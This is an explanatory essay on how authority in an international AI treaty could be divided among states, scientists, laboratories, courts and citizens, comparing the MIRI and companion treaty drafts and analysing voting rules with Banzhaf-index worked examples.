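# Dividing authority over an AI treaty so that no single actor controls it

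## What an AI treaty would govern, and what domination by one actor means

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have used treaties to cap their nuclear arsenals and to open chemical plants to foreign inspectors. An AI treaty would similarly limit how developers build or release the most capable AI systems, and would give somebody the power to check whether they comply and to act when they do not.

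That power is worth a great deal. An inspector who may enter any data centre can see some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and a body that can stop a company's work can also decide which company or country stays ahead. So anyone drafting such a treaty has to both make the rules effective and make sure that no single government, company or official controls them.

### Parties, organs and the secretariat

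A state that has accepted a treaty's obligations is a party to it. Signing usually only declares an intention to join, and the obligations begin only after the state ratifies the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The parties act together through organs, the bodies that the treaty creates. These typically include an assembly of all parties, often a smaller council, and sometimes a court. Most organs meet for a few days or weeks a year. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat carries on the work, led by a director-general or secretary-general. It prepares the papers, keeps the files and, where the treaty provides for inspections, may employ the inspectors.

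The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, has most of these parts in a mild form. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the full text. The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. The Conference has no staff of its own and uses the Council's. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they negotiate, and no court rules on the dispute.

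The power to amend the convention lies partly outside the Conference of the Parties. Any party may propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, decides whether to approve it. Canada has signed the convention but is not a member of the Council, so if it ratified, it could propose an amendment but not vote on its approval. An approved amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so Canada could also block any amendment by not accepting it, as could a country as small as Andorra. This is a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone.

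### What a treaty could regulate

Laboratories, meaning the companies and institutes that develop the most capable models, make a model by training it. During training, thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months using a huge body of data. Models trained with more calculations have generally been more capable, and calculations can be counted, so a treaty can set a Compute threshold, which is the number of training calculations above which a rule applies.

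A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six calculations per weight for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 10^12 weights and 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would need about 139 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they have run can also work out the most calculations that any training run there could have used, without seeing the model. The threshold becomes outdated as better methods get the same ability out of fewer calculations. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower it, and whoever holds that power decides whose work the treaty covers.

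Chips and data centres are physical, which makes them easier to regulate than software. A treaty could require a register of chip sales, licences for large data centres, or inspections. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Chatham House, the London think tank, names NVIDIA and TSMC as the chipmakers and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the infrastructure suppliers. Having so few suppliers makes inspection easier, but it equally helps any government that wants to put pressure on others.

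Releasing a model is a separate matter from training it. A laboratory can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies once it has published the weights, so a rule on release has to apply before publication. Countries that only buy AI want a different kind of control. In November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that her government should have, as a condition of the sale, a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency (allAfrica, 2026).

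Incident reports are probably the least intrusive item on the list. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued at the same meeting that openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the people who know about a near miss are usually those who had it, and they have reasons not to report it.

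### Domination, and how it differs from influence

An actor dominates an AI treaty if it can get its way under the treaty, or escape its rules, without anyone else being able to stop it. Escaping the rules matters as much as getting its way, because a powerful state may have little interest in running the treaty but strongly want to avoid being bound by it.

Influence differs from domination, and no treaty could work without it. A delegation with the best engineers and the clearest draft will often persuade the others, but they can still vote no, ask someone else, or commission their own study. A strong delegation has influence if the others' refusal has an effect, and dominates if it has none, even if it is polite and has never used its power. For example, officials who know that a donor could close their department next year will feel pressure to comply even if the donor never threatens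 them.

Capture is the process by which a body comes to serve an actor it was meant to check or be independent of. It can take years and can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A check is a power one body holds to block, review, expose or reverse what another does.

An actor can dominate a treaty by controlling its decisions, information or resources. A hypothetical treaty with forty parties, a council of nine states and a small team of inspectors can illustrate this.

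A single member can block the council's decisions if they must be unanimous. Suppose the council can suspend a training run only if all nine members agree, and inspectors find that a laboratory in Country A has exceeded the compute threshold. If eight members vote to suspend the run and Country A votes against, the run continues, and the other members can't stop it even though they know about the breach.

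Under a simple majority rule, A would lose its veto, but one actor could still control a decision by controlling the information behind it. For example, the council might have to judge whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, when only the laboratory that made the model has the staff and equipment to test it. The laboratory runs twelve tests and reports nine. The council members vote freely and in good faith on those nine results, and reach the answer the laboratory wanted.

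Suppose the council then hires its own testers, who need resources. Country B pays half of their budget through a voluntary gift that it renews each January. In October the director plans an inspection of a data centre in B. In November B's ambassador mentions that next year's gift is under review. The inspection is postponed to the spring and then dropped. Supplying chips or staff can give an actor the same influence as supplying money. For example, testers who rent computing time from a laboratory can test only for as long as that laboratory lets them.

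A better voting rule would not have addressed the missing three tests or the gift, and it has drawbacks of its own. Country A's veto looks like an abuse in the example, but a smaller state might have insisted on the same veto to stop eight rivals from shutting down its only laboratory. Removing the veto would leave that state without this protection, but if every state had one, the council might never suspend anything. Most of the checks available to a drafter have a similar drawback, causing delay if not deadlock.

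### Five places to put authority

States make treaties, but a treaty can give real powers to actors other than states. In political science, polycentric governance means rule by several decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. For AI, the plausible centres are states, scientists, laboratories, courts and citizens.

States have law and force, so they are the only actors on the list that can send police to a data centre, stop chips at customs or fine a company. Their main weakness is a lack of knowledge. Chatham House finds that regulators do not have the computing power to evaluate frontier models (the most capable of their time) themselves, so they depend on what developers report or choose to show them. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute. That was a large sum for such a body, but according to Chatham House,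 major private laboratories spend more than that in a single week.

Laboratory staff see a dangerous ability before regulators or anyone else outside does, and unlike regulators, they can halt a training run in minutes. But they also earn their living from the models. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Barbados that power was already moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". If he is right, a treaty needs to guard against domination by companies and individuals as well as by governments.

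Scientists can produce findings that rival governments both accept, as long as neither government chose or paid those scientists. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is based on this idea. Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. But a scientific panel cannot compel a laboratory to give it access, and its findings are not binding.

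A court can settle what a disputed clause means, give its reasons in public and apply the same reading to large and small states. But it cannot act until someone with standing, the right to bring a case, brings one. It is also slow and relies on others to carry out its judgments.

Citizens bear the consequences and can give or withhold consent. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres complained that whole societies were being subjected to an experiment they had never consented to. Citizens whom a treaty body picks by lot have no post to keep and may also have no contract to protect. They have little time and start with little technical knowledge, so whoever briefs them gains some of the control over information that the laboratory had in the example above.

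The five do not have equal power. A court or a citizens' panel has a role only if states write one into the treaty, and a state that dislikes the result can decline to join. This gives the countries with the leading laboratories leverage over the treaty's design before any vote.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe convention, the closest thing to a general AI treaty, is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, made by the European Union on 15 May, which counts towards the five but not as one of the three from member states. The convention can enter into force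 only after at least three months have passed since the fifth ratification, so it could not have done so by December even if enough governments had ratified it in November. Until it enters into force it binds nobody, except that signatories have a general duty not to defeat its purpose.

The convention's entry into force would change little for frontier training. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run fits this research exclusion almost exactly. Each party declares how it will deal with companies. Norway has chosen to apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has said that it will take "other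 appropriate measures". Each party is also to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but can decide this for itself.

The EU's AI Act binds companies and includes a compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. But the Act is EU legislation, which states outside the EU have no part in making, and it does not ban training runs above the threshold.

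The main UN forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first session had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the breadth that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. The Dialogue produces non-binding summaries.

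On 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His proposals included common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The framework would not be a treaty either, as Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit. He described it as something countries could build their own safety institutions on (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The summit ended with a call to action. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

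The United States and China have been talking separately, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained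 how that would work. These are political understandings, not treaty obligations, and the military one concerns the use of AI, not its training. An arrangement between two governments also leaves room for domination, since each can excuse the other and no third country has a way to object.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact, which is still only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and Britain would pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. There are also the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted since 2025, and the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies.

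Chatham House gives a reason for each of the two leading powers to refuse anything stronger. The United States can regulate its own laboratories, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The announcements of autumn 2026 do not remove either objection. Given China's objection, it is more likely to consent to a treaty that relies on counting chips and the hours they run than to one that sends inspectors to examine the models.

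## Listing the treaty's powers and deciding which to separate

Dividing authority means assigning particular powers to different actors, so a drafter has to begin by listing those powers. A treaty strong enough to limit frontier training contains at least ten. Two are setting the rules and adjusting the compute threshold and other numbers in them as the technology changes. Three more are finding facts, giving or refusing permission for particular activities, and ordering a pause when something looks dangerous. Another two apply when a state seems to have broken the rules, and these are judging the dispute and deciding on a punishment. The remaining three concern how the treaty itself is run, and they are appointing its officials, setting its budget and amending its text.

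For each power, the drafter then needs to know who proposes, who decides, who can block, and who reviews the decision. Knowing who decides is not enough, because a proposer can control an outcome without casting a vote. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals whose compute thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Suppose most members of an assembly want 10^24, but only the director-general may put a number to the vote. If the director-general offers them 10^25 or no limit at all, they will vote for 10^25.

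The proposals and laws in that review also differ over who should update the threshold. One proposal would have all the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to update it together, while the EU's AI Act leaves the job to officials in the EU's AI Office.

### Delegation and pooling

Political scientists distinguish between delegating a power and pooling it, and *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) sets out the distinction in detail. States delegate a power when they give it to a body that acts independently of them, such as a secretariat or a court. They pool a power when they keep it but use it jointly, through votes, so that a decision can bind a state that opposed it.

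Hooghe and Marks argue that states delegate authority and pool it for different reasons. Delegation saves effort, because a large organisation with a wide remit cannot have every member negotiate every detail. Pooling depends on whether states are willing to give up their vetoes. An organisation can therefore have a powerful staff that any member can stop, or decide everything by majority vote with hardly any staff. A state that delegates has to worry about who controls the officials, while a state that pools has to worry about being outvoted by a coalition of other states.

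*How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, a chapter on measuring delegation and pooling in 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010, uses an inventory much like the one above. It covers six kinds of actor, five stages of decision and six areas, such as the budget and the suspension of members. It gives the example of the World Intellectual Property Organization, where the conference of all members can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but only after two older unions inside the organisation have each approved the change by a three-quarters majority. Anyone who looked up only the conference's rule would think that amendments were easy. The chapter also finds that in 2010, 27 of the sampled organisations had no independent body for settling disputes, and ten had a single body that both made the rules and carried them out.

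Some evidence suggests that international organisations work better when member states give up their vetoes. *Decision-making in international organizations*, a statistical study, found that pooling more authority in this way improved decision-making performance by itself, while delegating authority to the organisation helped when non-state groups had more access to it.

### The MIRI draft, power by power

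The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a full treaty text in November 2025 that can serve as a test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as one example of such an agreement. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, requires supervision of those above 10^22, and restricts research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses and expect governments to negotiate the rest.

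The agreement has two organs. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, though it can admit others. Parties outside the council have no assembly. The Coalition Technical Body is the secretariat, under a director-general. Council decisions that the draft calls "proactive" need consensus, and each council member can also veto any decision of the technical body. The council sets overall policy and adopts the budget, which its members pay for on a scale they set. It appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her early.

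The table puts the draft through the inventory. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Power | Proposes | Decides | Can block | Reviews | Other states | Courts | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting policy | Not stated | Council | US or China | Review conference | May debate if invited | – | – |
| Changing thresholds | Director-general | Technical body | US or China | Council | – | – | – |
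| Finding facts by challenge inspection | Any party or the council | Council | US or China | US and China, separately | May request an inspection | – | May report violations |
| Permitting training runs | Host state | US and Chinese inspectors | US, China or technical body | – | May apply | – | – |
| Ordering a pause | Not stated | Technical body | US or China | Technical body | – | – | – |
| Judging disputes | Any party | Council | US or China | – | May complain | – | – |
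| Punishing | Not stated | Council | US or China | – | May act alone as a last resort | – | – |
| Appointing the director-general | Not stated | Council | US or China | Council, by recall | – | – | – |
| Setting the budget | Not stated | Council | US or China | – | – | – | – |
| Amending the text | Council | Council | US or China | Review conference | May suggest changes | – | – |

The United States and China can each block all ten powers, even in their own case. Suppose the technical body sees alarming abilities in a model that an American laboratory is training, and orders a pause. The United States can veto the order. If the laboratory carries on, China can complain, but the council can find a violation only if the United States agrees that there was one. (This assumes that finding a violation counts as a "proactive" decision. The draft does not define the word, and a real treaty would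 have to.)

The usual remedy is to bar a member from voting in its own case. That fails in a council of two founders, China and the United States, because each would be the other's only judge. The draft therefore offers no ruling if the two disagree about a breach by one of them. It does let any party with credible evidence act alone against a dangerous project, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or a military attack only as a last resort. The council reviews such actions afterwards, but it cannot rule against either founder.

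Scher and colleagues can cite the Cold War missile treaties as precedent, since those treaties also left each side to check on the other. They also record the end of one of them, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later dropped its own commitment.

Other states have far less protection. Each may send a representative to the division that interprets the research ban, and all may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives that conference no power to reverse anything. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council's two members, Washington and Beijing, agree on it. The drafters' commentary describes this bar as high, but the two could rewrite Brazil's obligations without Brazil's consent, whereas under the Council of Europe convention even Andorra could block a change. To leave the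 treaty, Brazil would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

The column for courts is empty, although the article on disputes borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages its parties to take cases to the International Court of Justice. Citizens appear only as whistleblowers, whom the parties must protect from retaliation.

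In Hooghe and Marks's terms, the two founders delegate a good deal of authority, since the technical body can change thresholds and pause training, but they pool almost none. Neither term fits the other parties well, because they mostly hand their powers to two other states.

### The companion draft

The aim of stopping superintelligence does not require any of this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and much of the same wording, but its institutions resemble those of the United Nations.

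In this version, all parties sit in a conference with one vote each. The conference sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen council members for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto on this council. The council decides most matters by majority, including whether to hold a challenge inspection. Appointing or recalling the director-general takes a two-thirds vote, which is ten votes if all fifteen members vote. The five permanent members therefore cannot choose a director by themselves, and they are one vote short of being able to block one. All parties pay towards the budget on a scale derived from the UN's.

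The If Anyone Builds It draft is rigid about amendments. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends a change, the process is quicker, and the change passes unless even one party rejects it within 90 days.

Under the companion draft, a majority of the council could find the United States in breach, but the members might never be able to fix the voting rules if those rules worked badly. A majority could not make that finding under the MIRI draft. Two governments can change anything in the MIRI draft, but they cannot enforce it against each other. Neither draft includes courts or gives citizens a vote or a seat.

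### Few hands or many

The first argument for giving authority to only a few actors is speed. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when the fewest parties have to consent to a change. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold that nobody could change for eight years would be out of date by a factor of about 6,500. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took that long to enter into force after three years of negotiation, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The paper also compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months. The round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months, though it also cut tariffs further.

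The MIRI draft's ban on research is meant to slow the threefold trend, but even a slower trend would make a fixed threshold obsolete. This is a good reason to let a small body change thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let two states rewrite everybody's obligations, because rules about who may vote or who appoints the director do not go out of date every few months.

The need for secrecy is also a reason to limit access to information, but it supports a small, independent staff more than a small council. A register of every large chip cluster in the world would be valuable to spies, and each government with access to it adds another possible leak. The technical body in the MIRI draft passes everything it learns to the United States and China, so a French laboratory's training plans would stay hidden from most of the world but reach the governments of its strongest competitors. The companion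 draft keeps information about declared runs inside the agency unless the agency finds a violation.

The treaty also needs members that can make it work. Abecassis, one of the MIRI drafters, compares the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. On this view, the United States will not join a treaty that lets others outvote it. Cihon and colleagues note that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, though powerful central institutions, had American backing from the start and may only have formalized power that already existed.

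An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough, even by the drafters' estimates. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They expect influence, benefits and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in all the other countries. That may be enough to get governments to sign, but searching for hidden chips takes continuing effort from local police and customs officers, and a government with no say over the rules has less reason to make that effort.

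The main arguments for dividing authority among several institutions are that it makes a treaty more resilient, more legitimate and better able to correct mistakes. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, as Cihon and colleagues point out, and everything it covers suffers if it fails. Parallel institutions fail completely only if they all fail at once. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) similarly argues that scattered veto points make manipulation from the centre harder, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that overlapping authorities can back each other up. These arguments are theoretical, and Cihon and colleagues also raise the main objection to them. Powerful actors can afford to send people to every forum, while small states and charities often cannot, so the rich may find a system of many bodies easier to capture. Having many bodies protects a treaty only if no single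 actor can control them all.

Existing arrangements have little legitimacy. In 2024 the United Nations examined seven leading AI initiatives and found that only the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

Authority can also be divided among separate institutions, with no single treaty over them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, funds, scientific panels and clubs of large economies. Such a system can make progress on several problems at once, involve different members for different tasks, and start before anyone has ratified a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, contradictions and forum shopping,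 which means taking an issue to whichever body will give the preferred answer.

Cihon and colleagues give an example of contradiction and one of forum shopping. For years, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, although these are potent greenhouse gases and climate negotiators were trying to cut such emissions. In the second example, developing countries wanted a UN trade body to handle intellectual property, but rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization. AI already has competing venues. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes the body that China promotes as an extension of Beijing's long-standing wish to make rules rather than follow them.

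Whether to divide a power among several bodies depends on what the power is. If several bodies could each permit a training run, a laboratory would need approval from only the most lenient of them, so permission has to come from one system. Fact-finding benefits from having several bodies, because only one of them needs to find a hidden data centre. A treaty can therefore have a single limit and several independent groups checking whether anyone has exceeded it.

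Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and doubts that the choice of structure decides very much. He is reviewing a 600-page book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, and notes that the book uses "we" more than 400 times without identifying who would build the institutions. States control markets, chips and the companies themselves, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. State power is also less steady than it looks. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce them.

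The inventory is still useful, but Chesterman's argument shows that the table above needs another column, where a drafter should list who could obstruct each formal power in practice. Laboratories, for example, have no formal power in either draft, yet the technical body could hardly judge a model without their cooperation. Authority is barely divided between two organs if both depend on the same government for money or the same company for information.

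### A rule for splitting powers

A workable rule is to split a power if its holder could use it to escape the treaty or expand its own authority, or if nobody could undo a mistake in time. Any other power can stay with a single actor, with another actor reviewing its use afterwards. A power counts as split only if at least one of the actors who propose, decide on, block or review its use does not depend on the others for votes, money or a job.

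The power to amend has to be split first, because whoever holds it can change all the other powers. Amendments to the articles that divide authority need consent from well beyond the council, but amendments to technical annexes do not. The powers to judge and punish also have to be split, because neither the accused nor the accuser should decide alone. The MIRI draft can't meet that condition until its council has a third member or there is an outside judge. Control over appointments and the budget has to be split too, because an actor that controls the judges' jobs or salaries may be able to sway their votes.

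One body can have the power to lower a threshold for a limited time, because the work this stops can resume later. Raising a threshold should take the agreement of two bodies, because it may allow a model whose weights nobody can recall once they are public. One body can also order a short pause, as long as another has to confirm any extension and the laboratory's own government cannot cancel the pause alone. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to pause to an international network of AI safety institutes, which might prevent such a cancellation if no institute could block a pause in its own country. Even a brief mistaken pause can make a laboratory lose its lead, so the time limit has to be short.

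Duplicating the power to find facts matters more than dividing it, so several bodies should be free to investigate, and none should be able to stop the others. The secretariat can keep the chip register and schedule meetings.

Each split adds another actor who can block a decision, so the treaty also has to state what happens when the holders of a power disagree. A training run should not start if they cannot agree on a permit, and a pause should end on the date already set if they cannot agree to extend it.

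## Choosing voting rules for states

A treaty that gives a power jointly to several states must also set their voting rule, which can matter more than which states are members. In the MIRI draft, the council's two members must agree, so either can block any decision. A council of forty that decided by consensus would give every member the same veto.

### Whom each rule favours

In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote. This favours small states, since a majority of the UN's 193 members could contain less than a tenth of the world's people. In an AI treaty, the same rule would give a state with no AI laboratories as much say over a training limit as the United States. Small states can reply that their citizens bear the risks of models trained elsewhere, and that in most other settings they have no influence at all. But a large state that keeps losing votes may ignore the results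 or leave the treaty.

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no party formally objects. This does not protect all parties equally, because it favours whoever likes the existing situation. Who that is depends on what happens when nothing passes. Deadlock stops the laboratories if the treaty forbids large training runs unless a council permits them, but lets them carry on if the treaty allows such runs unless the council suspends them. Blocking a proposal alone also strains a state's diplomatic relations, which is a greater risk for a small state that depends on its neighbours than for a large one.

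Some treaties give vetoes to particular states by name. The UN Security Council can pass a resolution on a matter of substance only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and none of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. Named vetoes can keep powerful states inside an organisation, but they also protect those states when they are accused. The Security Council vetoes are also hard to remove, because all five states would have to ratify their removal. A treaty that named the leading AI countries of 2026 would have the same problem if other countries were leading by 2046.

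Votes can instead be weighted, and the basis for the weights largely determines who wins. Weighting by population would give China and India together more than a third of the votes. Weighting by financial contributions would favour rich states and let them buy influence openly. Weighting by computing power might give the United States a majority by itself, and states could gain votes by building more of the data centres that the treaty is meant to limit.

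A supermajority rule requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, such as two-thirds or 85%. It protects minorities, but it also lets a smaller group block a proposal. A double majority rule requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A law therefore needs support from some large states and many smaller ones. Germany, France and Italy together have more than 35% of the population and could otherwise block any law, so the EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four states.

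### Why voting weight is not voting power

In 1958 the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Many decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, any group of them had either at least 12 votes or at most 10. Luxembourg's single vote, about 6% of the total, could therefore never change the result of these decisions.

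The Banzhaf index measures this. The British scientist Lionel Penrose had the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it independently in 1965. A coalition here means any set of members who vote yes. It wins if it has enough votes to pass a proposal. A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. The member's Banzhaf index is the number of its swings divided by the total number of swings that all members have:

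Banzhaf index of a member = its swings ÷ everyone's swings

Suppose a treaty council has five members, A, B, C, D and E, with weights of 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible coalitions, including the empty one.

If a proposal needs 51 votes, 14 of the 16 coalitions that include A win. The exceptions are A alone, with 45 votes, and A with E, with 50. Without A, the only winning coalition is the other four together, with 55, which brings the total to 15. A has a swing in 13 of its 14 winning coalitions, because the others can win without it only when all five vote yes. B has three swings, in AB, ABE and BCDE. C and D also have three each, by the same reasoning, and E has one, in BCDE. The total is 23 swings, so A's index is 13/23, or about 57%. B and D have the same power, even though B has two and a half times D's weight.

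If a proposal needs 85 votes, a winning coalition can be missing at most 15. Only ABCDE, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE and ABC win. All five need both A and B, so A and B each now have a veto and five swings. C has three swings, in ABCD, ABCE and ABC. D and E have one each, both in ABDE.

Under a double majority of 51 votes and at least three members, A now needs two partners, and any two are enough. Eleven coalitions that include A win, and so does BCDE, for a total of 12. A has ten swings. Each of the others has four, three in coalitions with A and one other member, and one in BCDE.

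| | Weight | Swings with 51 votes needed | Swings with 85 votes needed | Swings with 51 votes and three members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 13 (57%) | 5 (33%) | 10 (38%) |
| B | 25 | 3 (13%) | 5 (33%) | 4 (15%) |
| C | 15 | 3 (13%) | 3 (20%) | 4 (15%) |
| D | 10 | 3 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 4 (15%) |
| E | 5 | 1 (4%) | 1 (7%) | 4 (15%) |
| All swings | | 23 | 15 | 26 |
| Winning coalitions, out of 32 | | 15 | 5 | 12 |
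| Members with a veto | | None | A and B | None |

### The trade between domination and deadlock

A's index falls from 57% to 33% when the requirement rises from 51 to 85 votes, even though A gains a veto. The index percentages always add up to 100, so they measure how members share power, not how much power there is to get something done. The raw counts are more informative. A can turn 13 of the 17 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them when 51 votes are needed, but only 5 of 27 when 85 are needed. By staying out, A can defeat 13 of the 15 winning coalitions under the 51-vote rule and all of them under the 85-vote rule. The higher requirement makes it much harder for A to get its way but guarantees that it can block a rule it dislikes. Both powers are forms of domination, and a drafter who looked only at the index would see that the first had shrunk but not that the second had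 grown.

The higher requirement also makes deadlock more likely. If every member voted by tossing a coin, a proposal would pass 47% of the time with 51 votes needed, 16% with 85 needed, and 38% under the double majority. Governments do not vote at random, so these figures are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting results. By this measure, the double majority limits A with a fairly small increase in the chance of deadlock. It removes three of the 15 winning coalitions and cuts A's share of power by about a third.

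Each of the five would have an index of 20% under either unanimity or a simple majority with one vote apiece. The index doesn't reflect how often proposals would pass under each rule. If members voted by coin toss, a simple majority would pass half of all proposals and unanimity about 3%. For the UN Security Council, the calculation gives each permanent member about 17% of the power and each elected member less than 2%. Only 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of yes and no votes among its fifteen members pass a resolution.

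The index also assumes that members decide independently. Suppose A promises E cheap chips, and E always votes with A in return. Together they have 50 of the 100 votes, which leaves the other three members with 50, one short of a majority. A now has a veto in practice, even under the double majority, which formally gave no member a veto. One remedy is to cap each member's weight at 40 and leave the excess votes unused. The total would then be 95 and a majority 48, so B, C and D could pass a proposal without A or E.

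No voting formula can account for a state's threat to leave the treaty. If one state hosts all the laboratories that the treaty covers, the others may outvote it, but they know that their decision will have no effect if it withdraws. Whether the threat works depends on what that state would lose by leaving. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a chip agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would give a state that buys its chips abroad a strong reason to stay, but it would do much less to keep in a state that controls the supply.

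### An unnamed veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by each member's financial quota. Most decisions take a simple majority, but the most important ones, such as changing the quotas, take 85%. Any member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block those decisions. The United States has about 16.5%, which gives it a veto even though the IMF's articles do not mention one.

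The IMF's voting threshold has also changed in line with American interests. Amending the IMF's articles originally required 80% of the votes and three-fifths of the members. As the American share fell below 20% in the 1970s, the members raised the vote requirement to 85%, which preserved the American veto. An AI treaty's threshold could change in a similar way. Its drafters may choose a supermajority that no state can block alone, but later negotiators could raise it when they revise the voting weights. Requiring a double majority for any change to the voting rules would make that harder, but a state that already has a veto over everything else can still bargain for a higher threshold.

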